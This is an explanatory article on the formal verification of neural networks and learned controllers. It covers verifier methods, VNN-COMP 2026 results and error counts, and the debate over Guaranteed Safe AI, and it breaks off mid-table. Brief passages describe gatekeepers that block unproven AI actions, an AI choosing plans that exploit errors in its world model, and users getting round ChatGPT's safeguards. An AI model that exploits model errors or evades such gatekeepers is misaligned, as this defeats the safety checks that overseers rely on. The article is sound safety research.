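# Trust in formally verified safety properties of neural networks and learned controllers

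## What a verifier proves about a neural network

Neural network verification uses software to prove that a neural network behaves in a stated way for every input in a stated range. The verifier treats the network as a mathematical function. Its inputs are numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph or the distance and speed of an approaching aircraft. The network applies a long series of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps to them and outputs a few numbers, which the surrounding program turns into a label or a command. The multipliers, called weights, come from training on examples, and a reviewer can learn almost nothing about how the network will behave by reading them.

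Engineers test neural networks, but each test covers a single input, and the range of admissible inputs is usually infinite (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). The untested inputs matter in practice because changes too small for a person to notice can alter how a network classifies an image (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*). A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property for the whole range of inputs at once. Early work on verification concerned networks that act as controllers, such as the aircraft collision-avoidance network ACAS Xu. Since 2020, the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers on common problems.

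A positive result from a verifier is a mathematical theorem about a formula and the file that stores the network. Many further assumptions must hold before we can conclude anything from it about an aircraft or a camera.

### The query and its verdicts

A verification query has three parts: a network f, a set C of inputs, and a function h that turns the network's output into a single score, positive when the output is acceptable. The verifier has to establish that

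for all x in C, h(f(x)) > 0.

The most studied property is local robustness. For a photograph that the network correctly classifies as a stop sign, C is the set of all images in which no pixel differs from the photograph by more than a small amount ε, and h is the network's score for "stop sign" minus its highest score for any other label. If h is positive throughout C, changing each pixel by at most ε cannot change the network's classification.

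In practice, verifiers check whether the property has a counterexample, meaning some x in C for which h(f(x)) ≤ 0. SAT, for "satisfiable", therefore means that a counterexample exists and the property is false, while UNSAT means that none exists and the property holds. A run can also end without a verdict because time ran out or the method was too coarse.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every true one. Neither quality is worth much alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound, and one that always answers UNSAT (no counterexample exists) is complete, but it also reports every false property as proved. Trust in a result depends on soundness, while completeness affects how often the verifier produces one.

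### Why one verdict is easy to check

A SAT verdict comes with a counterexample, which anyone can check by running it through the network and looking at the output, without knowing how the verifier found it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers ran every submitted counterexample through one fixed version of a standard program for executing networks and compared the result with the specification.

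An UNSAT verdict has no such witness. It is a claim about infinitely many inputs, so no finite number of test runs can confirm it. "Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks", the 2017 paper that introduced an early verifier, proved that these queries are NP-complete even for simple networks. This means that a counterexample is quick to check but, as far as anyone knows, can be very slow to find. Nothing guarantees an equally short proof that no counterexample exists.

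The competition's rules have to account for this asymmetry. A correct verdict earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, but for most queries nobody knows the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, the tool that returned SAT must produce a valid counterexample, or the UNSAT verdicts stand. In a 2026 benchmark of 200 robustness queries about small vision transformers (image classifiers built on the architecture that language models use), a tool named ACT returned UNSAT every time. No other tool returned it for more than 123 queries. Since nobody found a counterexample, all 200 verdicts were scored as correct. They may well be correct, but the rules provided no way to check. The team that proposed the benchmark had warned that it might fail to expose soundness errors, because they had filtered out most queries with counterexamples. Some verifiers can now write a proof certificate,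 a record of their reasoning that another program can check. Ladner and colleagues list mandatory proofs for UNSAT verdicts as a longer-term goal.

### A worked example

How a verifier arrives at UNSAT is easiest to follow on a very small network. Let it have two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1).

ReLU, the most common nonlinear step in these networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The property is that y stays below 1.5, so h(y) = 1.5 − y. A person can see that y is the distance |x1 − x2| and cannot exceed 1, but a verifier has to compute bounds.

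The bounds that take the least computation are intervals, which the verifier propagates through the network one step at a time. Both x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 lie between −1 and 1. After ReLU, each lies between 0 and 1, so their sum y lies between 0 and 2. The bound y ≤ 2 is sound, since no input gives more, but it cannot settle whether y exceeds 1.5. It is loose because interval arithmetic does not track how the two terms are related, and so adds maxima that occur at different inputs. ReLU(x1 − x2) reaches 1 only at x1 = 1, x2 = 0, and ReLU(x2 − x1) only at x1 = 0, x2 = 1.

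Now split the problem on the sign of x1 − x2.

- If x1 ≥ x2, then ReLU(x2 − x1) is 0 and ReLU(x1 − x2) is at most 1, so y ≤ 1.
- If x1 < x2, then ReLU(x1 − x2) is 0 and ReLU(x2 − x1) is at most 1, so again y ≤ 1.

Every input falls under one of the two cases, so y ≤ 1 everywhere and the property holds. The verdict is UNSAT.

Splitting the input range also works, but less neatly. Halving the range of x1 alone lowers the interval bound to exactly 1.5, which isn't enough because the bound must be below 1.5. Halving both ranges gives four squares, each with a bound of 1.

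### Linear bounds

Large verifiers use linear bounds, which are better than intervals because they preserve the dependence on a shared variable. Let z = x1 − x2. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2, the line joining the endpoints of its graph, and ReLU(−z) is at most (1 − z)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels z and gives y ≤ 1 without any splitting.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how the same step extends to a network with many layers. Their verifier, α,β-CROWN, is the one that has won most editions of VNN-COMP. It starts at the output, where the score h(f(x)) is a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons, and replaces each ReLU by a straight line that bounds it from the safe side: a line below the graph where the neuron's weight in the sum is positive, a line above it where the weight is negative.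 What remains is a linear expression in the neurons one layer down. The program repeats the step until it reaches the inputs and has

h(f(x)) ≥ a·x + b for all x in C.

If C is a box, the right-hand side is smallest when each input with a positive coefficient is at the bottom of its range and each input with a negative coefficient is at the top. If that smallest value is positive, the property is proved. The whole pass takes about as long as one gradient computation in training.

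If a neuron's input stays positive or stays negative throughout C, ReLU is exactly linear there and needs no approximation. The error comes from the "unstable" neurons, whose input can have either sign. For an unstable neuron with input between l and u, the upper line runs from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u). The lower line can be αz for any α from 0 to 1, and α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the bound. In theory, any permitted slope keeps the bound sound, and a poor choice only makes it looser.

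The gain over intervals grows quickly with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin went back to intervals for parts of the calculation so that they could split it across two graphics processors. This moved the output bounds by about 4 to 6 units on a four-layer digit classifier and by more than 700 on a six-layer one. The bounds were still sound, but bounds that loose would rarely settle a query.

### Branch and bound

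Linear bounds can also be too loose. Extending the example to y = |x1 − x2| + |x1 + x2 − 1| takes four ReLU neurons. The true maximum on the unit square is again 1, but the linear bounds are 1 for each absolute value and 2 for the sum, because the two absolute values again peak at different inputs and no variable cancels between their bounds. Splitting on the sign of x1 − x2 still leaves a bound of 2. The verifier also has to split on the sign of x1 + x2 − 1. In each of the four resulting cases, y equals one of 2x1 − 1, 1 − 2x1, 2x2 − 1 or 1 − 2x2, none of which exceeds 1.

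This method, called branch and bound, computes a rough bound, splits the cases that the bound fails to settle, and repeats. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes that a counterexample to the original query exists exactly when one exists in some sub-problem, so settling every sub-problem settles the original query. The method is complete for ReLU networks because, in principle, it must end: there are finitely many neurons, and the network is exactly linear once the sign of each is fixed. However, k unstable neurons can produce up to 2^k cases. Much current research is about which neuron to split next.

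Adding the split condition that a neuron's input is positive does not automatically improve a linear-bound program's bounds elsewhere, because the program treats each neuron separately. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes the remedy used in α,β-CROWN, which adds a multiple β of the split condition to the linear bound, in a form that keeps the bound valid wherever the condition holds, and tunes β together with the slopes. Each case then needs only another pass of the same arithmetic, which takes little compute, and a graphics processor can handle thousands of cases at a time.

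Branch and bound is a compromise between two earlier approaches. It approximates first and does further work only where the approximation fails. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Fukuda and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with exact encodings, which hand the entire network to a general-purpose solver and fail on large networks, and with pure approximation, which is fast but raises false alarms.

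In a typical run, α,β-CROWN first attacks the network, following gradients from many starting points towards a violation. If that fails, it computes linear bounds once, then starts splitting. In *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026), which covers image classifiers of 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters, the opening attack found every SAT case on all four benchmarks before any splitting. VNN-COMP 2026 allows a rougher comparison, because one entrant, SuperSimple, is designed to stop after the attack and the linear bounds. It returned 1,007 correct SAT verdicts against 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but only 544 UNSAT verdicts against 1,982. Splitting, the most elaborate part of a verifier, therefore contributes mainly to UNSAT verdicts, which outsiders cannot easily check.

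### The present reach of complete verification

The regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 queries in 24 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced it in two months, using an AI coding tool to write the program. All 186 ACAS Xu queries, some of which once took days or never finished, can now be solved within a limit of about two minutes each.

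The number of parameters in a network does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 queries on the largest network in the contest, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of those queries allowed changes to only a few pixels. The vision transformers that ACT reported as fully verified have about 70,000 parameters, but α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 77 of their 200 queries. The transformers' internal operations are harder to bound with straight lines, and the benchmark excludes queries that simple bounds could settle.

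A percentage based on contest queries also depends on which queries people chose to submit. For a more systematic figure, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. The classifiers had been trained with "certified training", which is meant to make networks both robust and easy to verify. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 (about 5%) timed out, with rates ranging from 1.3% to 14.3% across the networks.

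Even five percent undecided is enough to make comparisons between networks unreliable. The network with the 14.3% rate has a certified accuracy of 60.3%, meaning that it classified this share of the images correctly and the verifier proved it robust on them. A narrower version of the same network reached 66.0%, with 6.6% undecided. If every undecided query were true, the wider network would reach 74.6% and the narrower one 72.6%, so nobody knows which is more robust. Better tuning might resolve some of the timeouts. Kaulen used the verifier's standard settings, as did Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, which acknowledges that careful tuning is crucial for strong results. For the competition, Kaulen selected 60 of these queries, favouring harder ones, and α,β-CROWN solved 38 with an average time limit of six minutes.

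### What a verified result depends on

Even when a sound algorithm returns UNSAT, the result still depends on other things being correct. The trusted base of a verified result is everything that must be correct for the result to be true but is assumed correct without being checked. People who rely on the result for safety must include more than the verifier in that base.

Verification starts with a requirement in ordinary language, such as "the car recognises stop signs", and an expert writes a formula to represent it. The verifier does not check whether the formula matches the requirement. For image networks, the formula nearly always expresses a substitute for the requirement. Cordeiro and colleagues observe that a sensible requirement would cover the inputs the network will receive in use, but nobody has a mathematical definition of those inputs, so specifications cover small regions around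 known examples instead.

The verifier then reads two files: the network, usually converted to a format named ONNX, and the query, written in a language named VNN-LIB. A robustness property that fits on one line of mathematics can take a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB, and whoever writes the query has to turn "for all" into a description of a counterexample by hand. Until 2026 neither format had a precise definition. The ONNX documentation described the convolution operator, a basic component of image networks, in a single vague sentence, and Ladner and colleagues report that every verifier had its own program for reading VNN-LIB, with subtle differences in what each accepted. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives the query language a formal syntax, a type system and a formal semantics. The new version is independent of any particular release of ONNX and specifies only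 what it needs from a network format, so the meaning of the network file itself has to be defined separately.

The guarantee also depends on the verifier, a large program tuned for speed, and on the machine that runs the network. Most verifiers model the network in exact real arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds at every step, and the order of operations can vary with the hardware. Strictly speaking, the deployed network is therefore a different function from the one in the proof.

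The last link is the model of the network's surroundings. A network usually sits inside a larger system that prepares its inputs and acts on its outputs. Cordeiro and colleagues split the argument for such a system into three proofs: that the network satisfies its formula, that the network and the code around it together then satisfy a requirement in real-world terms, and that the whole program is safe if that requirement holds. Verifiers of the kind in VNN-COMP supply only the first. A proof about a learned controller also needs a description of the physics. One VNN-COMP benchmark tests whether a neural controller keeps a small drone stable, and α,β-CROWN solved all 80 of its queries. To keep the problem within reach of ordinary verifiers, the benchmark's designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a second neural network trained to imitate them. The 68 UNSAT verdicts among those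 80 are therefore about the imitation. They carry over to the original equations only as far as the imitation is accurate, and to a real drone only as far as the equations are accurate too.

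## Five views on when a verified result deserves belief

Researchers disagree about which of these assumptions most needs attention. Some concentrate on the verifier's reasoning, others on the formula, the running code or the model of the environment. Five positions cover most of the debate. They overlap, and several people hold more than one, but they lead to different answers about whether to rely on an UNSAT verdict.

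### A tested verifier is enough

Under the rules of VNN-COMP, an UNSAT verdict counts as correct unless a rival tool produces a counterexample. This is more a working habit than a doctrine, but there is a good case for it. The bounding methods have soundness proofs on paper, so a false UNSAT verdict must come from a programming mistake or a rounding error. Separate teams write the tools and are unlikely to all make the same mistake, and a single counterexample is enough to expose the error.

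The scoring also penalizes errors heavily. A wrong UNSAT verdict loses points on average if rival tools find the counterexample more than one time in sixteen. They probably find it much more often than that, judging by the opening attack's record in the lookahead-lemma experiments. That record may overstate the attack's success rate, though, because nobody can count the counterexamples that every tool missed.

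Singh and Chawla (2025), in *Formal Methods are the Principled Foundation of Safe AI*, argue that formal methods in general give stronger grounds for trust than intuition, bug finding or benchmarking. The same comparison favours an unchecked verifier, because an engineer who rejects its result usually has to rely on tests instead.

Comparing tools offers little protection against wrong results when one tool far outperforms the others, as ACT did on the vision transformers, yet these are the cases where a new result is most interesting.

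### Only a checked proof is enough

Komendantskaya (2025) argues in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* for relying on independent proof checkers. Even complete verifiers have bugs and numerical imprecision that can make them unsound, and an attacker can exploit these flaws. The tested-verifier view has no good answer to the attacker, because competitions test verifiers on queries chosen for other reasons, while someone who wants an UNSAT verdict for a bad network can search for the rare query on which the verifier fails.

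SMT solvers, general-purpose programs that decide logical formulas, had the same problem earlier. Their designers made the solvers output evidence for their answers, which a separate checker then examined. If the checker is sound, a bug in the solver can leave the user without an answer but cannot cause a false theorem to be accepted.

Komendantskaya requires that the checker be much simpler than the verifier and that its own code come with strong guarantees. Isac and colleagues met the first requirement for the verifier Marabou by reducing the checking to a classical theorem about systems of linear equations, applied along the tree of cases that Marabou had explored. But they wrote their checker in C++, so its code and rounding could still contain errors. Desmartin and colleagues then built a checker in the proof assistant Imandra, where the program runs in exact arithmetic and can be proved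 correct in the same language.

Checking certificates becomes more attractive as AI writes more of the verification tools. Few people would want to audit an AI-written verifier like Vibecheck, but whether a certificate passes doesn't depend on what produced it. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, compares a proof to a needle in a haystack, hard to find but easy to recognise. In his talk *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025), he says a proof checker takes 300 lines of Python. That figure is for proofs about ordinary software, and a certificate that splits a network into thousands of cases may be far less convenient to check.

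### Prove the verifier correct once

If someone proves that a verifier's code never returns a false UNSAT verdict, that proof covers every later UNSAT verdict. Nobody has to write, store or check certificates, so this also works for verifiers that have no certificate format. It saves the most work when the same tool answers thousands of queries.

Nora Ammann directs the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency. Ammann's programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), cites seL4 as a precedent for software of this kind. seL4 is a formally verified operating-system kernel that withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

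The main objection is the amount of work involved. Komendantskaya, drawing on work by Wu and colleagues, describes a mature neural network verifier as a complex library for several platforms and judges its direct verification "close to infeasible". Two alternatives are to write a smaller verifier with the proof in mind or to give the work to AI. Tegmark reports that AI systems' success rate at proving that existing code meets its specification rose from 68% to 96% in a year. When the AI had to write the code as well as the proof, it succeeded on 82% of tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Verifying a verifier tuned for graphics processors is presumably a much bigger job than most of those tasks, but with success rates rising this fast, it may not stay close to infeasible for long.

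In practice, this view is close to certificate checking, because the Imandra checker is itself a program that was proved correct once. Both camps want a machine-checked proof that a program is correct, but they disagree on whether that program should be the verifier or the checker.

### The weak links lie outside the proof

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) distinguishes four levels. A property is something that should always or never be true, a specification describes what the system does, an implementation does it, and reality is what people ultimately care about. Each gap between neighbouring levels causes substantial difficulty for formal methods. Hatfield-Dodds speaks as a builder of Hypothesis, a testing library used by about a million developers. Hypothesis skips the specification and checks properties directly against the running program.

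A neural network verifier connects a specification to a mathematical model of the implementation. Certificates and verified tools strengthen only that connection. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a formal tool to show that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs. They had no proof about the landing itself, or even about a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software, so even a perfect proof of the software would leave the other 80%.

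Hatfield-Dodds likes verification and wants it used alongside other methods. Dickson expects proofs about the approximate models inside self-driving cars to help save thousands of lives a year. Both object to treating such proofs as guarantees about the world.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, accept that a proof about a network is not enough by itself, and propose to bring the surroundings into the proof. The paper has 17 authors, among them Tegmark and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Their framework has three parts:

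- a world model, which describes mathematically what would happen as a result of an AI system's output;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable and should ideally come from collective deliberation;
- a verifier, which produces an auditable guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Without a world model, a verifier can only relate a network's outputs to its inputs, as in local robustness, but harm depends on outcomes. The guarantee can be a proof that the specification is never violated, a proven upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges to such a bound given enough computation.

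The paper grades each part by how much safety it would provide. The scale for world models starts at having no model and rises through simulators learned from data and causal models audited by experts to models verified as sound abstractions of physical law. Its top level is for specifications that hold in all possible worlds and so need no model. Verifiers, which the paper defines broadly, range from ad hoc testing to a proof that a person can read, and only the top three of the eleven levels support strong guarantees. On these scales, a typical robustness result from VNN-COMP would score about 9 out of 10 for its verifier, 3 out of 7 for its specification and 0 for its world model.

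Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone is not enough to ensure safety. Developers evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Theory has made other technologies much safer. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but once engineers understood the mechanics, fewer than 0.4% collapsed per decade.

They also have an answer for errors in the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a policy provably meets its specification within the model for n steps. Then the policy is safe in reality with probability at least

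(1 − ε)^n.

With ε at one in a thousand, this gives 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. A 99% guarantee over 1,000 steps needs ε of about one in 100,000. The harder problem is knowing ε, because it has to hold for the policy that the system actually adopts. An AI that searches widely for plans that look good in the model may settle on one because the model is wrong about it.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make a stronger claim in *Provably safe systems*, that proof is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence. In an earlier talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described the goal as making harm "impossible according to the laws of physics".

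### Dickson's objections and the replies

Dickson criticized both papers together. Ammann, a co-author of the framework, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025), speaking only for the framework, not for every use of formal methods.

Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world, so we can expect at best guarantees about rough approximations, over short periods. Ammann agrees that the guarantees concern a model, but replies that a model can be imprecise and still sound, provided it errs on the safe side. For example, a model that implies only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees can be right without giving the exact temperature.

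Neural network verifiers use bounds in the same way, and they too may produce a sound bound that is too loose to prove anything. Ammann's example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation, which imitated the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The robot beats most people, but as Ammann acknowledges, the simulation has no certified error bound, so the example does not show that we can avoid the problem of loose bounds. A robot can win at table tennis with a model that is usually good enough, but a safety guarantee needs a model whose errors stay within known limits.

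Ammann has a better answer to the problem that proofs cover only short periods. An advanced controller runs the system, and a simpler one serves as a backup. Before each step, the verifier checks only that the backup could still bring the system to safety if the advanced controller continued for about two more steps. If the check fails, the backup takes over. Repeating these short-term proofs can protect a system for a long time without anyone proving the advanced controller safe. The method works where engineers have a reliable backup and know which states it can recover from, as they might for a vehicle.

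The views also differ on how strong the guarantee must be. Dickson reads the advocates as promising failure rates of zero. Ammann calls this a false dichotomy, because a proven bound on a probability lies between certainty and a mere estimate, and says that the framework does not promise "100% safety". This correction is fair to Dalrymple and colleagues, but Tegmark's remark about the laws of physics shows that Dickson's reading has some basis in what advocates have said.

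In the discussion under the original post, Dickson added that a small failure rate is not very reassuring when people are trying to cause the failure. If a DNA synthesiser has a 1% chance of making a forbidden pathogen on each attempt, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing it at least once. Dickson also suspects that a guarantee with 50% confidence would need almost as much modelling as one near 100%, though nobody in the exchange has tested this.

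The next objection is that the most serious threats are too complex to model. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus harms people would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. By comparison, researchers in 2022 simulated one minimal cell for 20 minutes.

Ammann replies that safety requires a much cruder calculation. One could test each protein a virus encodes against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the sequence if any pair might let the virus enter a cell. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies. But screening for cell entry does little to rule out other routes to harm, such as the one Dickson had named, the insertion of a sequence into human DNA by gene editing. Ammann presents the scheme as an illustration and says it is beyond current capabilities.

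Steve Omohundro, Tegmark's co-author, defends a narrower claim in a reply to Hatfield-Dodds. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine cannot make any others. Checking sequences against a list does not require simulating the body. This defense does not cover another proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, an AI that verifies that the risk of harmful use of a given sequence stays below a bound.

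Ammann concedes that natural language is too open a domain for a formal specification of chatbot safety. The framework is also poorly suited to problems that depend on what individual people do. It works better for power grids, supply chains and similar systems that science understands well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate.

Dickson also doubts that anyone could gather the initial data such models need. A map of one-millionth of a human brain took Google years and filled 1.4 petabytes. Ammann answers that only an exact prediction needs complete initial data, and that a bound can allow for unmeasured details. This works for systems in which small differences stay small, but if the differences grow quickly, the bounds soon become too wide to rule anything out.

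Both sides agreed that AI would help with theorem proving. Dickson doubted that it would solve modelling and specification in time, because decades of expert work on them had not been enough and AI might become good enough only when it was already dangerous. Omohundro, replying under Dickson's post, cited experts who expected PhD-level theorem proving by 2026 and predicted that it would "open the floodgates" to safety applications. Ammann expected AI assistants to draft models and find gaps in specifications, and people to audit the result.

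AI has progressed quickly since then. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said that every frontier model of the past year had exceeded expectations. This supports the optimists' claims about proofs, which Dickson had largely accepted, but it is weaker evidence about models of the physical world.

Dickson's last objection is that even with a flawless proof about a machine, a buyer still needs a way to know that the proof describes the machine being bought, and that this machine has no hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication backed by tamper-resistant hardware, and accepts that the buyer must then trust the hardware. The reply is incomplete, and Ammann seems to agree, since the 2026 thesis still lists among its open challenges how an outsider can know that a proof "actually pertains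 to the system in question".

### Hatfield-Dodds's three arguments

Hatfield-Dodds's talk overlaps with Dickson's post but focuses on the network itself. It argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far beyond what formal tools can usefully handle, and that conclusions that treat its floating-point numbers as real numbers are irrelevant. Ammann largely agrees about large models but replies that the framework does not try to prove anything about their weights. Omohundro describes the alternative, a "gatekeeper" between the AI and the world. The AI may compute in any way, but it must submit a proof with each proposed action, and the gatekeeper blocks the action if the proof fails.

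This answers the argument about size, but it limits the AI to tasks for which it can supply a proof. Verifiers can already handle networks the size of small learned controllers, so for those controllers the remark about floating-point numbers is the one that matters.

Hatfield-Dodds's second argument is that someone still has to show that a world model matches reality, and might do better to study the threats directly. Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated this objection, writing that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world and that a world model makes them explicit so that others can challenge them. This is a good reason to write a model down, but it doesn't show that the model is accurate.

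They also argue that if an AI can carry out dangerous plans reliably, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This argument seems weaker, because a plan needs only one path that works, while a guarantee has to cover every path. People may also be unable to read the AI's own model.

Finally, Hatfield-Dodds welcomes the use of AI to write verified software but doubts that this can replace generally capable AI, because ordinary programs will not match machine learning at what it does best, and because running a tool AI in a simple loop turns it into an agent. Omohundro answers that a safe tool would accept only formal problem statements and return solutions with proofs, and that trustworthy infrastructure would block misuse. This answer depends on having such infrastructure act as a gatekeeper nearly everywhere, which is as much a political problem as a technical one.

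In a short comment under Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds remained unpersuaded, complaining that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue for feasibility but the dangers of near-future AI to argue for importance. This criticism is hard to dismiss. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could add up, especially if they protect critical infrastructure, but that is a claim about resilience, not a guarantee about the most powerful systems.

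Hatfield-Dodds also calls runtime monitoring an excellent idea that would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This objection does count against the word "guaranteed", but it is less convincing as a case against monitoring a verified system, because a proof that depends on an assumption is more useful when a monitor checks whether the assumption still holds.

Hatfield-Dodds called the programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the paper was less than a year old. Hatfield-Dodds also bet a supporter of the framework $10,000 against $1,000 that, by the end of 2026, nobody will have produced a formally verified design for an unpickable mechanical lock, with at least three physical copies.

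### How the advocates' plans have changed

ARIA had planned a larger demonstration through its *Safeguarded AI* programme, which aimed to use AI in physical systems under quantitative safety guarantees and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. According to the programme page, ARIA has since dropped the second funding call for such applications and now focuses mainly on cybersecurity. Existing projects will run to completion, and ARIA still hopes to pursue physical systems later.

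The reason given is that AI had advanced fast enough to disprove a founding hypothesis, that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann adds in the thesis that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Neither point means that the modelling failed, but the large experiment that might have answered Dickson has not taken place. The programme now concentrates on software, where Dickson always thought proofs worked.

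Tegmark's 2025 talk similarly proposes that we stop planning to deploy the most powerful networks and instead use them to write formally verified programs. This avoids verifying a huge network, but a person still has to write the specification. The newsletter *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025), formerly "Progress in GSAI", described the framework paper as "very scifi" and preferred easier, less controversial work. A related post, *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, rejects as a straw man the idea of writing alignment into a specification and proving an AI correct, because a powerful optimiser would exploit any formula for human values.

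The two sides now agree more about where the risk lies. Ammann expects that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds could accept that claim. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is probably compatible with it too, since it says formal verification gives a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions" and adds that current methods cannot give strong assurance about frontier systems. The remaining dispute is over how many of those assumptions people can satisfy, and for which systems.

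### Where the views part

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) judges formal evidence by whether the proofs are sound, whether the tools are qualified, and how well the verified model matches the real system. The five views differ on six more specific questions, and evidence can at least narrow the disagreement on most of them.

- How often do verifiers err? If false UNSAT verdicts are rare accidents, testing and comparison may be enough for ordinary uses. If they recur, or an attacker can produce them at will, the case for independent checking is strong.
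- What does checking cost? Where a certificate adds little to the time of a run, there is hardly a reason to go without one. Where it multiplies the time, or rules out the fastest methods, users have to choose between a checked answer and an answer to a harder query.
- Can one proof of the tool replace the checking of each result? Much depends on whether the proof covers the fast program that people want to use or only a slower one written for the purpose.
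- Do proofs cover the code that runs? A proof about real numbers may survive rounding if it leaves enough margin. Hatfield-Dodds's dismissal is too quick if engineers can bound the difference, and right if they cannot.
- Do models of the surroundings hold? *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to research in which world models come with a measurable error. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors anywhere from observation to feedback can propagate into unsafe decisions.
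- Do the formulas say what people meant? Certificates and verified tools give no help here, since both take the formula as given. Advocates of Guaranteed Safe AI hope that an explicit formula lets outsiders find the mistakes, which requires that outsiders can read it.

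## How often verifiers have been wrong

Most of the public evidence on verifiers' mistakes comes from VNN-COMP and from test problems whose answers researchers set in advance. The competition mainly measures whether verdicts are true. A faulty verifier can return UNSAT for a property that happens to hold without proving it, so a user who relies on an UNSAT verdict also needs to know whether the tool proved the property.

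### What the scoring rewards

With 10 points for a correct answer and a loss of 150 for an incorrect one, a tool that is right with probability p can expect

10p − 150(1 − p) = 160p − 150

points from answering, against 0 for giving no verdict. Answering pays whenever p is above 150/160, or 93.75%, even if the organisers catch every error. They don't, because a false UNSAT verdict earns its 10 points unless another tool produces a counterexample. If rivals catch half of a tool's errors, answering pays above 87.5%.

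The rules also limit how much a tool can lose. Ladner and colleagues convert the points on each benchmark to a score between 0 and 100, and a negative total becomes 0. On safeNLP, a set of 1,080 queries about small sentence classifiers, the verifier NeuralSAT lost 12,900 points in penalties and finished with −3,270, so it scored 0, the same as if it had not entered that benchmark. But without its penalties there and on one other benchmark, it would have placed third overall instead of fourth.

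In four of the 24 regular benchmarks, which together had 484 queries, no tool found a counterexample, so no tool could lose points there for a false UNSAT verdict. According to the published tallies, a program that answered UNSAT to all 3,373 queries without analyzing the networks would have scored about 477, more than two of the thirteen entrants but far below the winner's 2,344.

### The error counts of 2026

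The regular track of 2026 produced 1,135 penalties, very unevenly spread.

| Tool | UNSAT verdicts credited | Penalties | Where the penalties fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1 | SoundnessBench |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 0 | |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 94 | safeNLP 86, SoundnessBench 8 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 0 | |
| NNV | 1,028 | 0 | |
| Bright | 1,026 | 0 | |
| CORA | 878 | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 799 | 10 | distribution shift 7, ACAS Xu 3 |
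| nnenum | 683 | 58 | safeNLP 54, three others 4 |
| n2v | 632 | 0 | |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| Agate | 254 | 955 | 17 benchmarks |
| SobolBox | 204 | 2 | image generators |

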